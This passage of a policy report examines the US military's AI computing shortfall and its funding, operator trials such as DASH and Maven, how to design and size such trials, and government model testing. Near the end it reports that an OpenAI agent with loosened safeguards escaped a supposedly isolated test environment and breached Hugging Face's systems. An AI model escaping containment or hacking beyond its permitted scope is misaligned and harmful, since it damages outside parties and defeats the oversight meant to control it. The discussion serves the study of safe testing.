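The agencies and the Pentagon had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could house the new chips. Even with the money, they would have faced a significant delay, because they run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud and Amazon cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre for them. Classified data centres are physically separate and have stricter security. Staff could work on some problems on unclassified networks in the meantime, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

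The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to deal with the problem, partly for infrastructure that can support Grace Blackwell. To get some capacity sooner, it was also reprogramming $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had already approved for something else. At $15 million a rack, $800 million would buy at most 53 racks, and fewer once the agencies had paid for power and cooling. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for the whole National Intelligence Program in 2027, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, so the $9 billion is equal to 11% of that request.

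The account relies on unnamed officials, and the White House refused to discuss the shortfall. But Stanley said much the same publicly that month, calling computing power a bottleneck and saying the Pentagon was looking for more at every classification level. He worried that soldiers' demand for AI would exceed the supply, so even if the Pentagon bought enough chips to meet May's demand, it could soon be short again.

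### What Congress has done

Congress had to approve the $9 billion, and there is no public sign that it has. The request was secret, so it is hard to follow, but it may be part of a larger one. On 24 June the White House asked for $87.6 billion in extra funding, mostly for what it described as urgent needs related to the Iran war. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) includes $12.1 billion for the Pentagon's "other classified programs", with no further explanation.

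The chip money would fit within the $12.1 billion line. CSIS's *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, assumes that about $1 billion of that line is for the war and the rest is for classified purchases and other intelligence work. The rest could include a large order for chips, but it could just as well be for satellites.

Some computing money may also be in the unclassified part of the request. CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* reports that Hegseth told senators almost $12 billion would go to drones, target tracking from space, satellite networks, advanced computing and other priorities. He was probably describing the published lines for drones, space systems, and cybersecurity and autonomy, which add up to $11.5 billion. Nothing public shows how much of that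 money is for computing.

Several members of the House subcommittee that handles defence spending reportedly also asked for details at a closed hearing on 1 July. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) notes that the letter is too brief to show whether the administration had asked for the same things in its regular 2027 budget.

Democrats opposed the request because of the war, so Republicans turned to reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill with a simple majority. In July the House took the first step by adopting a budget resolution. It allows the House Intelligence Committee to draft up to $13 billion in spending, close to the $12.1 billion in the June letter. Fortune (2026) links the resolution to the White House's request for war costs and classified programmes. But a budget resolution provides no money. Both chambers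 have to agree on one before they can pass the spending bill, and the Senate postponed its vote until after the August recess.

*Trump pushes $350B military bill* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Senate had still not voted on the $350 billion military package by the midterm elections in November. On 12 November, Trump urged Republican senators to pass it before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to the headline of CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*.

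The government could also fund computing power through the ordinary defence budget. A Senate bill from November would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted to obtain through reconciliation. The main investments named in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* include munitions and shipbuilding but not AI computing. Such a list would not normally include classified spending, so outsiders can infer little from the omission.

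Like chips, AI software for military commands lacks secure funding. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most of the money for it comes from operations and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs and which the Iran war has drained. He found no dedicated money for such software in the June request. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges the commercial interest. His point about the accounts still matters for computing, because an agency that rents chips in the cloud must pay for them every month. A one-time grant can pay for a data centre but leave commanders without the money to use it.

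### Where the chips may come from

Several projects should add capacity, though most will come too late for the shortage of 2026.

| Route | Cost | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government cloud expansion | Up to $50 billion | Announced in November 2025 | Amazon planned to start building in 2026 |
| Amazon and NVIDIA, 100,000 GPUs for the US government | Not announced | Announced on 26 August 2026 | Planned, with no completion date |
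| CoreWeave with Leidos | Not announced | Announced on 30 July 2026 | Planned, with no opening date |
| Mission and Vision at Los Alamos | Not given with the July 2026 plans | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 | In development |
| Stratus, inside classified facilities | Not given | Under way by April 2026 | Installing GPUs |
| NSPM-11 computing roadmap | Provides no money itself | Due on 3 September 2026 | No public version found |

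Amazon's programme is the largest. The company said in 2025 that it would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for government customers, at classification levels from unclassified to top secret. Amazon pays for construction and recovers the money through usage charges, so agencies avoid a large upfront cost but depend even more on one supplier.

The more specific plan with NVIDIA would put 100,000 GPUs on secure Amazon infrastructure for federal and national security work, including work at IL6 and above, according to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026). At 72 GPUs per rack, that is nearly 1,400 racks, more than 90 times what the agency with ten agents per user needed. If most of the GPUs went to classified networks, the shortage there could end. But the companies have not said how many will, and the wider programme, which will add 2 million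 GPUs to Amazon's data centres around the world, runs through 2027 and 2028. It is also unclear whether the 100,000 GPUs are part of the $50 billion or in addition to it.

In June, Amazon also offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026). Credits lower an agency's bill but do not add chips to classified networks, and during a shortage they could lengthen the wait for them.

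CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the biggest AI companies, would give the agencies another supplier. It plans to install its platform in data centres accredited as sensitive compartmented information facilities, the sealed sites where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. Leidos, a large defence contractor, will handle accreditation and secure design. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that the constraint is clearance rather than chips. This account and the shortage officials described in May can both be true, since CoreWeave has plenty of chips but the agencies need them in rooms they are allowed to use.

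Hewlett Packard Enterprise and NVIDIA are designing two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, with Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026), they expect Mission to be fully in service in 2027 and Vision in 2028. The machines will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform, the generation after Blackwell, and can run AI agents as well as traditional simulations. They should reduce the competition between secret and open research for time on Venado. Intelligence analysts in Washington are unlikely to benefit, because they work on a different network and the laboratory's scientists have priority on the machines.

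Military bases already house many classified data centres. In October 2025 the Air Force invited companies to lease about 3,000 acres on five bases for AI data centres. The companies would own what they built and could rent it to ordinary customers. A data centre on a base is therefore classified only if the agency also pays for cleared staff, secure rooms and a connection to the right network. The base mainly provides space and a guarded perimeter, and the developer still has to find enough electricity.

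The roadmap that the White House ordered in NSPM-11 could tie these projects together. To be useful, it would have to specify the number of chips for each network and year, their power supply, and the account that will pay for them. A single national total would hide shortages on individual networks, because 100,000 GPUs on one network don't help an analyst on another that has none.

### Borrowing commercial data centres in a crisis

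A government could also borrow commercial machines when demand peaks instead of building enough of its own. Major Katherine Carroll of the US Space Force, who also wrote *Outpaced*, the study of security approvals, proposed this in The Hill in April 2026. The article also appears on QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). Under emergency conditions defined in advance, the military would run classified work on GPUs in commercial data centres. Software would control who could see the data and ensure that no sensitive data remained on the machines.

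Carroll's main concern is retraining. In a war the enemy changes its equipment and tactics, so a model may soon fail to recognise its targets. Updating a modern model can take thousands of GPUs. If the military bought enough for the worst case, many would stand idle between crises, and it would have to bid against commercial buyers for chips that are already scarce. Companies invested an estimated $320 billion in AI hardware in 2025.

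Using commercial chips could make retraining much faster, but preparation could take up most of the time saved. If a retraining job takes 500,000 chip-hours and the work divides evenly, a classified data centre with 1,000 free chips would need about 21 days, and a commercial one with 5,000 chips would need just over four. This matches Carroll's claim that access to commercial chips could cut the time from weeks to days. But if officials took two weeks to approve the site, move the data and check the software, the job would finish after about 18 days. The military would then have saved less than three days by taking a serious security risk.

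The commercial chips also have to be available. In 2026 they were all in use, and Anthropic at times had to ration its own customers at peak hours. The government would need a contract that lets it displace paying customers at short notice for an agreed price. Carroll's model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree beforehand to lend the military their aircraft in an emergency. The comparison works well for the contract but less well for security, because a computer that has processed secrets may still contain some of them when it returns to commercial use.

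Carroll accepts that software controls are not foolproof. Classified data centres employ only US citizens and have military guards, whereas a commercial site may employ foreign nationals and has weaker physical security. Encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but the chips have to work on readable data at some point, and a technician who can open the cabinet can attack in ways that a hacker abroad cannot. A hostile intelligence service could place someone at a likely site years before a crisis. Carroll points out that Google Cloud already relies on software separation for sensitive government data. That data is unclassified, however, and the precedent shows only that the method is practical, not that it would withstand a state that badly wanted the contents.

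How much this matters depends on how long the data has to stay secret. The position of an enemy radar last night may be worthless to the enemy in a week, and a commander might reasonably accept some risk of a leak to find the next one sooner. The name of a human source can get someone killed decades later, so saving time never justifies putting it on a rented machine. Weights retrained on the data need the same care as the data itself.

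The military could get much of the benefit without moving any secrets. It could do most of the retraining in a commercial data centre on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images or invented examples, then carry the weights into the classified network and finish there on a small set of secret data. In the example above, if 80% of the work could happen outside, the 5,000 commercial chips would do it in a little over three days and the 1,000 classified chips would finish the rest in about four. The total would be about a week, compared with four days for the riskier plan and three weeks for doing all the work on the classified network. The method fails when most of what the model has to learn is in the secret data, as with a signal that only an intelligence agency has recorded.

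Carroll's advice against stockpiling chips looks weaker after the May reports that the agencies lacked enough modern chips for everyday work. She is right that chips bought only for emergencies would become outdated before they were used, since NVIDIA usually releases a new generation every year. But chips bought for everyday work would be in regular use, and they could also serve as the first reserve in a crisis if commanders decided in advance which routine jobs to stop.

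The commercial plan makes sense as a second reserve for short-lived secrets if the agencies choose the sites, vet the staff and test the software in peacetime. They could rehearse once a year with invented data and measure the time from the order to the first useful result.

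## Trials by operators

Once a model is running on an approved network with enough chips, the agency still has to find out which jobs it does well. Operators have to do much of this testing themselves, because the people who build AI tools seldom know the work. In July 2025, software teams spent two weeks building tools for the Air Force that matched weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said a typical mistake might be to pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for a cloudy sky. A programmer might not know to check for this mistake, which an experienced operator would catch at once.

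Operators also find uses that nobody planned. In December 2025, an infantry corporal gave the Pentagon's new chatbot an outline of a standard operating procedure and told it what he wanted included. According to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), the result covered points he had not considered, and he then helped his whole company write its procedures. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force special operations, said his command had to apply machine learning tools it already owned during the US campaign against Iran, Epic Fury.

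Finding a use for an AI tool is easier than proving its value. Conley credits one tool with saving many aircraft. He may be right, but the number saved depends on how many his command would have lost in the same campaign without the tool, which nobody can observe. A trial can make that comparison because some people do the task with the tool and others without it.

### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

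The Pentagon began by setting up Task Force Lima within its Chief Digital and AI Office in August 2023 to look for promising uses of generative AI and assess the risks. The task force issued early guidance for the whole department, and in late 2024 the office announced plans to close it.

Meanwhile, the services were offering their own chatbots, including the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. Procurement problems and disputes over data ownership kept these efforts fragmented, and few people used them. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025 (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Later in 2025, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael put the number at fewer than 50,000, or under 2% of a workforce of 3 million. The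 two officials may have counted different things, so the baseline for measuring growth since then is uncertain.

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By early February, five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026). The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool. The Air Force chose to retire NIPRGPT, while the Army let its staff keep the older tools.

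GenAI.mil had obvious advantages over its predecessors because it was on almost every government desktop and Secretary Hegseth had ordered everyone to use it. One senior Army official also thought Gemini was among the best models the military had given him. But another defence official told DefenseScoop that people were "furious" because the new portal could do less than NIPRGPT. The services presented the switch to GenAI.mil as part of becoming "AI-first" organisations, and the announcements that DefenseScoop describes mention no test comparing the two tools.

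### What the user counts leave out

The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique GenAI.mil users by early February 2026, and the War Department reported more than 1.3 million after five months. Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million by the start of July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 22 September, Mazol again gave a total of 1.7 million and said that about half a million of them seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day". Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a weekly figure of more than 2 million users in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

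These numbers conflict, because a portal cannot have more users in a week than it has had since it opened. Mazol's total was probably out of date or the weekly figure counted something else, such as accounts. The 1.5 million "daily users" that Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, are also doubtful, because the number of daily users would have had to fall by two-thirds by September. The figure was more likely the number of people who had ever logged in.

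The most useful official figure is the number of prompts, which the Pentagon put at "tens of millions" in the first five months. If that means 20 to 90 million, the 1.3 million users averaged 15 to 69 prompts each, or at most about three a week. A person can send 15 prompts in an hour while editing one memo. Since heavy users account for a large share of the total, many others must have tried the portal a few times and stopped using it.

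The counts also do not measure whether anyone's work improved. The Pentagon said that its staff were cutting many tasks "from months to days", but it did not name the tasks or say who had timed them. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that officials have also boasted of using AI to generate reports to Congress. Writing these reports faster is an improvement only if Congress learns as much from them as before.

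Orders to use the portal make the counts even harder to interpret. Hegseth wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", in a message that Joint Base San Antonio passed on to its staff. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that members of his team could not bring him a product unless they had run it through AI at least once. He wanted to force them to learn a new skill, which is a reasonable aim, but usage under such a rule doesn't show that his team finds AI helpful.

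Two days after the launch, the computer scientist Jim Purtilo said in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon's New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025) that it would be a missed opportunity if nobody studied the tool's effects in detail. The Pentagon could still do this cheaply by giving a new feature to a randomly chosen half of the offices three months early and comparing their work with that of the others.

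### What users reported

The launch surprised many of its intended users. Staff logged in to find a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI", and a senior Army official said his office at first wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the portal until someone told him which tasks it was for. A reservist who used it to draft 60-day training plans found the results acceptable, but they were generic and lacked military terminology.

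By default, the portal's Gemini could draw on stored copies of web pages, which one defence official called "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could switch this off, but the official said nobody had trained them and most would not know to look for the setting. Some online training was available at some point, because Joint Base San Antonio pointed its staff to it, but many users evidently had not seen it.

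By September 2026, the portal had models from three companies and more support. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that a GenAI.mil Task Force was improving workflows for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. In July, task force members had taught Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. But the official who had done four hours' work in 20 minutes at home still had no agents or programming interface at work.

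That twelvefold difference may reflect only the tasks that suited Claude best, but it suggests a cause the Pentagon could test. If most of the gap comes from the model's lack of access to users' email and files, the same model should save much more time once it has that access. The Pentagon could give 40 officials the same invented, unclassified tasks, let half use only the chat window and half use agents as well, and time both groups.

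Accounts like these are useful for finding faults, because one person is enough to discover a bad default setting. But the people who talk to reporters are often the most enthusiastic or the most annoyed, so their accounts are a poor guide to how much time a tool saves on average.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

The Air Force has published more measurements than most. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of two-week experiments at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each early experiment covered one. Developers watched operators work without AI, built a tool for that decision, and let the operators use it in a simulated battle.

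| Experiment | Decision | Teams building tools | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What actions are possible and permitted | 5 | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits a target | 7 | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, 30 times as many options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | What plan to follow | 7 | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of human plans |
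| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | 7 | Faster decisions in early data, with analysis unfinished |
| DASH, July 2026 | Command across air and space | Not stated | No performance figures published |

The published accounts do not give the number of operators or mention random assignment to conditions. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous and did not say which tools, if any, used a frontier model. The results are therefore better evidence about AI planning tools in general than about ChatGPT or Gemini.

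In DASH 1, US and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, they responded to more than twice as many problems with the software, and its error rate was on par with theirs. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* confirms that the unaided run came first, so the operators had more practice by the time they used the software. That may explain some of the improvement, though practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster.

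If operators produce three times as many valid solutions at the same error rate, they also produce three times as many wrong answers, which someone has to find before an aircraft acts on them.

In the DASH 2 experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the War Department's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem and 100 a minute, more than anyone could read. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid. At that rate, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. The tools ranked their suggestions, so an operator would probably look only at the first few, and the most useful measurement would be how often the top suggestion was right.

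Officials also disagree about the speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described recommendations as "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). General Claude recalled eight seconds for the software and 16 minutes for people, which is 120 times faster. He also recalled ten options from the software and three from the human team, which is far less than a thirtyfold increase. One airman put the unaided process at about ten minutes. Perhaps Ohlund was timing the whole decision and the general only the software's part, but readers cannot tell without a published definition.

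The operators shaped the tools by sitting beside the developers during 45-minute simulations and correcting the software when it went wrong. The software also sometimes led them to consider other options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that he would normally send a reconnaissance plane to investigate something, but that a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people in the DASH 3 trial took around 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans met that standard.

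Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the operators and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, and the operators forgot much of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form its software could use. The one-minute figure does not include this human work, and a real crisis might not allow time for it.

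The 97% is also the winning tool's score, while the 48% covers all the human plans. Picking the highest of several scores favours a tool that was lucky as well as good. Suppose seven tools would each get 80% of their plans right in the long run. If each produced 30 plans, chance alone would lift the best score to about 90% on average. A fair test would rerun the winning tool on new problems.

Even with these reservations, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance. The result is good evidence that software can outperform stressed people on unfamiliar problems when someone has prepared the data well, but weaker evidence about experienced planners doing their usual jobs. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing these options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

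In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one tool's output became the next one's input. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six with the tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). His comparison is an impression, and the team's extra week of practice may account for some of the improvement.

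The developers changed their software throughout the trial. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that they sat directly behind the operators and that the plans improved markedly in the second week. Working this closely with users is a good way to build a tool, but it makes the result hard to interpret because the tool and its users were both improving. The Air Force could separate the two effects by freezing the software on the last day and giving it to a crew that had never seen it.

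The next experiment took place in July, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley says in the same article that software assessed each run as it happened and showed developers and operators how the aided runs compared with the baseline. The Air Force evidently has the measurements, so it could easily publish them along with the number of crews.

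### Maven and the XVIII Airborne Corps

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps took a slower route with Maven, the targeting system described earlier. In 2020 it began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to MeriTalk (2024), the original aim was to use AI to spot possible targets in surveillance data and pass them digitally to a unit that could fire on them. Soldiers used the system, companies changed it, and soldiers tested the changes in the next exercise. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents this as a rare success in getting commercial software into military use.

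In the best-known result, the corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many considered it the most efficient in US history. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a US advocacy group, says the corps needed only 20 soldiers to match it.

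The apparent hundredfold saving in staff comes from comparing an exercise with a real war, and the corps did not run the same exercise without Maven. The staff in 2003 had older computers and communications and faced an enemy who was trying to hide and shoot back. A fairer comparison would give Maven to 20 soldiers and the best other tools available to another 20, and have both groups work on the same targets.

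The corps hoped to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers split them evenly, each would handle 50, or one every 72 seconds. A commander who had to approve each one personally would have 3.6 seconds per decision. At that pace, human approval may mean little, so a trial should also measure how many bad targets the soldiers notice and reject.

Reports from the Iran war have the same gap. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. This shows that forces used the system on a large scale, but not how many strikes hit the right target or how much of the increase came from having more aircraft and munitions ready.

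In September 2026, after Maven had moved off Claude, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. He was defending the move, and the users were comparing new models with an older one. Timing the models on the same requests would show which is fastest and would take an afternoon. A blind comparison of their answers would take longer but would help the Pentagon more in choosing between them.

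### Designing a trial

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to know whether a model helps analysts extract facts from shipping reports. It could design the trial as follows.

**The task should have a checkable outcome.** The agency takes 20 old reports that together contain 50 facts confirmed by later evidence, such as which ship visited which port. Each fact is worth two points. The agency should use cases that were never made public, because the model may have learned the answers to famous ones in training. A task such as "write a useful assessment" is closer to an analyst's real work but much harder to score.

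To record an unaided baseline, analysts complete a set of reports with their normal tools while someone times them. Without this baseline, the agency might credit the model with a speed its staff had already reached. If the analysts complete two sets, the agency also learns how much each person's scores vary between sets, which it needs to decide how many people to test.

The agency should decide at random which analysts use the model. If analysts can choose, the keen and technically skilled will pick the model and probably do better for reasons unrelated to it. The agency can pair analysts with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the model.

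The scorers should not know which answers came from analysts who had access to the model. Language models have a recognisable style that could give this away, so every analyst should fill in the same short form instead of writing paragraphs. Two people should independently score a sample of the forms to check whether they agree.

Trials should log errors and the time analysts spend checking the model's work. If a model drafts a summary in five minutes that would take an analyst an hour, but the analyst then spends 40 minutes checking it, the saving is 15 minutes, not 55. The log should also distinguish missed facts from invented ones, and wrong dates from misidentified ships, because these errors have different consequences.

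Small trials can miss rare errors. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 200 tasks, a trial with 34 tasks has an 84% chance of including none. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, which is encouraging, but how much this shows depends on how many outputs they checked. To find rare errors, the agency should run the model on thousands of cases without analysts, as laboratory tests do.

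**The agency should decide in advance what results would stop or expand the trial.** An official who writes these rules after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to continue. For instance, the agency might expand the trial if accuracy is at least as high as before and the total time falls by a quarter, and stop it if the model causes even one error that could expose a source. If neither happens, the agency could fix the tool and repeat the trial once.

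### How many people to test

A trial with too few people can miss a real benefit. How many people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect relative to the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If analysts average 70 points out of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, an improvement of half a standard deviation would raise the average to 76.

The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, four out of five such trials would detect it. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, two separate groups need roughly:

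*People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For an effect of 0.5, the formula gives 63 people per group. Because the agency has to estimate the spread from the trial's own data, it needs slightly more, about 64 per group or 128 in all. To detect an effect half as large, it would need four times as many people.

Few units can spare 128 analysts. The alternative is for each person to do one set of reports with the model and another without it. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the difference between strong and weak analysts:

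*People = 2 × (1 − correlation) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²*

If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, the formula gives 32 people, or about 34 after the correction. At a correlation of 0.8, about 15 people would be enough.

This design is weak because learning carries over from one set to the next. If a task takes 20 minutes at first, 16 after some practice, and 8 with practice and the model, an agency that always runs the unaided set first would report that the model made people two and a half times as fast, when it only doubled their speed. DASH 1 ran the unaided set first.

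Half the analysts should therefore start with the model and half without it, and the order of the two sets of reports should also vary between analysts. This balances out the gains from ordinary practice, but an analyst who has watched the model organise a search may copy its method in the unaided set, which would make the model look less useful than it is. If the agency suspects this, it can compare only the analysts' first sets, before anything has carried over. With just 17 people in each group, however, that comparison can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more.

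Trials of teams need more people because each team produces only one result. If a crew of five plans a battle together, 34 crews would take 170 people. Very large effects need few participants. An effect of two standard deviations would show up with about six people or crews in each group. The DASH experiments could therefore establish a large gain in speed with a few crews, but they would need many more to detect a modest change in the quality of decisions.

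### How trials go wrong

Prompt counts are easy to mistake for a measure of success because the software records them automatically. A user who retries nine times after a poor answer produces ten prompts, while one who gets a good answer immediately produces one, so a worse model can look more popular. Counts of agents have the same problem. Officials reported 100,000 agents in April 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" about a week later, but a useful count would include only agents that someone still ran a month after building them.

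Over-trust is more dangerous, and a better model can make it worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its users catch half of its mistakes, so 95% of the final answers are right. A new version is right 94% of the time, but users have come to rely on it and catch only a tenth of its mistakes. Now 94.6% of the final answers are right, slightly fewer than with the old version.

A trial can measure how often people accept a model's mistakes by including some cases in which the organisers know its answer is wrong. Soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop in December 2025 were worried about such mistakes, and asked who would be to blame if AI put one in a safety assessment for a rifle range and nobody caught it.

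Too little trust also wastes a good tool. In an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Tucker (2026) argues in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. People should trust a tool on the tasks where it has done well. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic but came to a sensible level of trust, calling some of the outputs "80% solutions" and using them as a starting point.

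Even a randomised trial can give misleading results if it relies on volunteers, because random assignment makes the two groups similar to each other but not to the rest of the workforce. If everyone in the trial already uses AI at home, the result applies to people like Mazol's half a million heavy users and not to the Air Force leader who refused to log in. The agency should draw names from the full staff list and record who declines. If it has to use volunteers, it should at least report results separately for people with and without experience of AI.

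Many successful trials also lead to nothing because nobody has budgeted for the next stage. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* credits Maven's development to a partnership between frontline soldiers and technology companies, which the corps kept going through years of exercises. Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* discusses Probasco's question of how to make that process permanent. The DASH companies face a harder transition because they build on an unclassified network with invented data, and it could take months to get their software certified for the classified systems that battle managers use.

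Before a trial starts, the agency should know which account would pay for the tool afterwards, which official would authorise it, and which accelerators it would run on. If the agency doesn't know these things, it should keep the trial small and tell participants that the trial is only research. Operators who give up two weeks for a tool they never see again will be harder to recruit next time.

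## Government testing before and after a model's release

Governments test models because operator trials are too small to catch rare errors and do not show what an enemy could do with the same model. A fitness test checks whether a model is good enough for the government's own work. A hostile-use test measures what the model could do for a hacker or a weapons builder, ideally before either can get it.

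### What each kind of test needs

Tests for hostile use and tests for fitness need different scoring. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network in 2% of its attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. By contrast, an agency would reject a translation model that was right only 2% of the time. Hostile-use testers should therefore give a model many attempts and good tools, and record the best it can do, while fitness testers should record how it usually performs and how badly it fails.

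| Testers need | For hostile-use tests | For fitness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Essential, because a warning after release may come too late | Useful, because approval can start sooner |
| A suitable version | One with fewer refusals | The exact version that staff will use |
| Computing power | Enough for many long attempts | Enough for thousands of routine tasks after every update |
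| Cleared experts | Hackers, weapons scientists, code-breakers | People who do the job |
| Secret questions | To hide what the government knows about weapons and weaknesses | To keep the answers out of training data |

A model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and someone who steals its weights can remove the safeguards. Testing only the public version would measure the safeguards without showing what the model could do without them.

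Removing a model's safeguards makes testing it dangerous. In July 2026 OpenAI loosened a model's cybersecurity safeguards to see how well it could find and exploit software flaws in a supposedly isolated environment. An agent escaped and breached part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models over five days. A government laboratory that tests models this way needs a network with no connection to outside networks and someone monitoring the test who can cut the power.

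The demand for computing power comes mostly from long tasks. If testers set 500 hacking tasks, allow ten attempts at each, and an attempt takes eight hours, the attempts take 40,000 hours in total. To finish in 20 days, testers must run 84 attempts at once. The chip shortage described earlier therefore limits testing as well as everyday use.

Classified test questions can expose secrets when a company runs the model on its own machines, because the company may be able to read the prompts. A question about a particular flaw in a radar, for example, reveals the flaw. The government can avoid this by running the model on its own accelerators, but the company then has to hand over unreleased weights, which is a much bigger concession than giving testers an account. If the company refuses, testers can use unclassified questions of similar difficulty and accept a less certain answer.

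### Pre-release access in 2026

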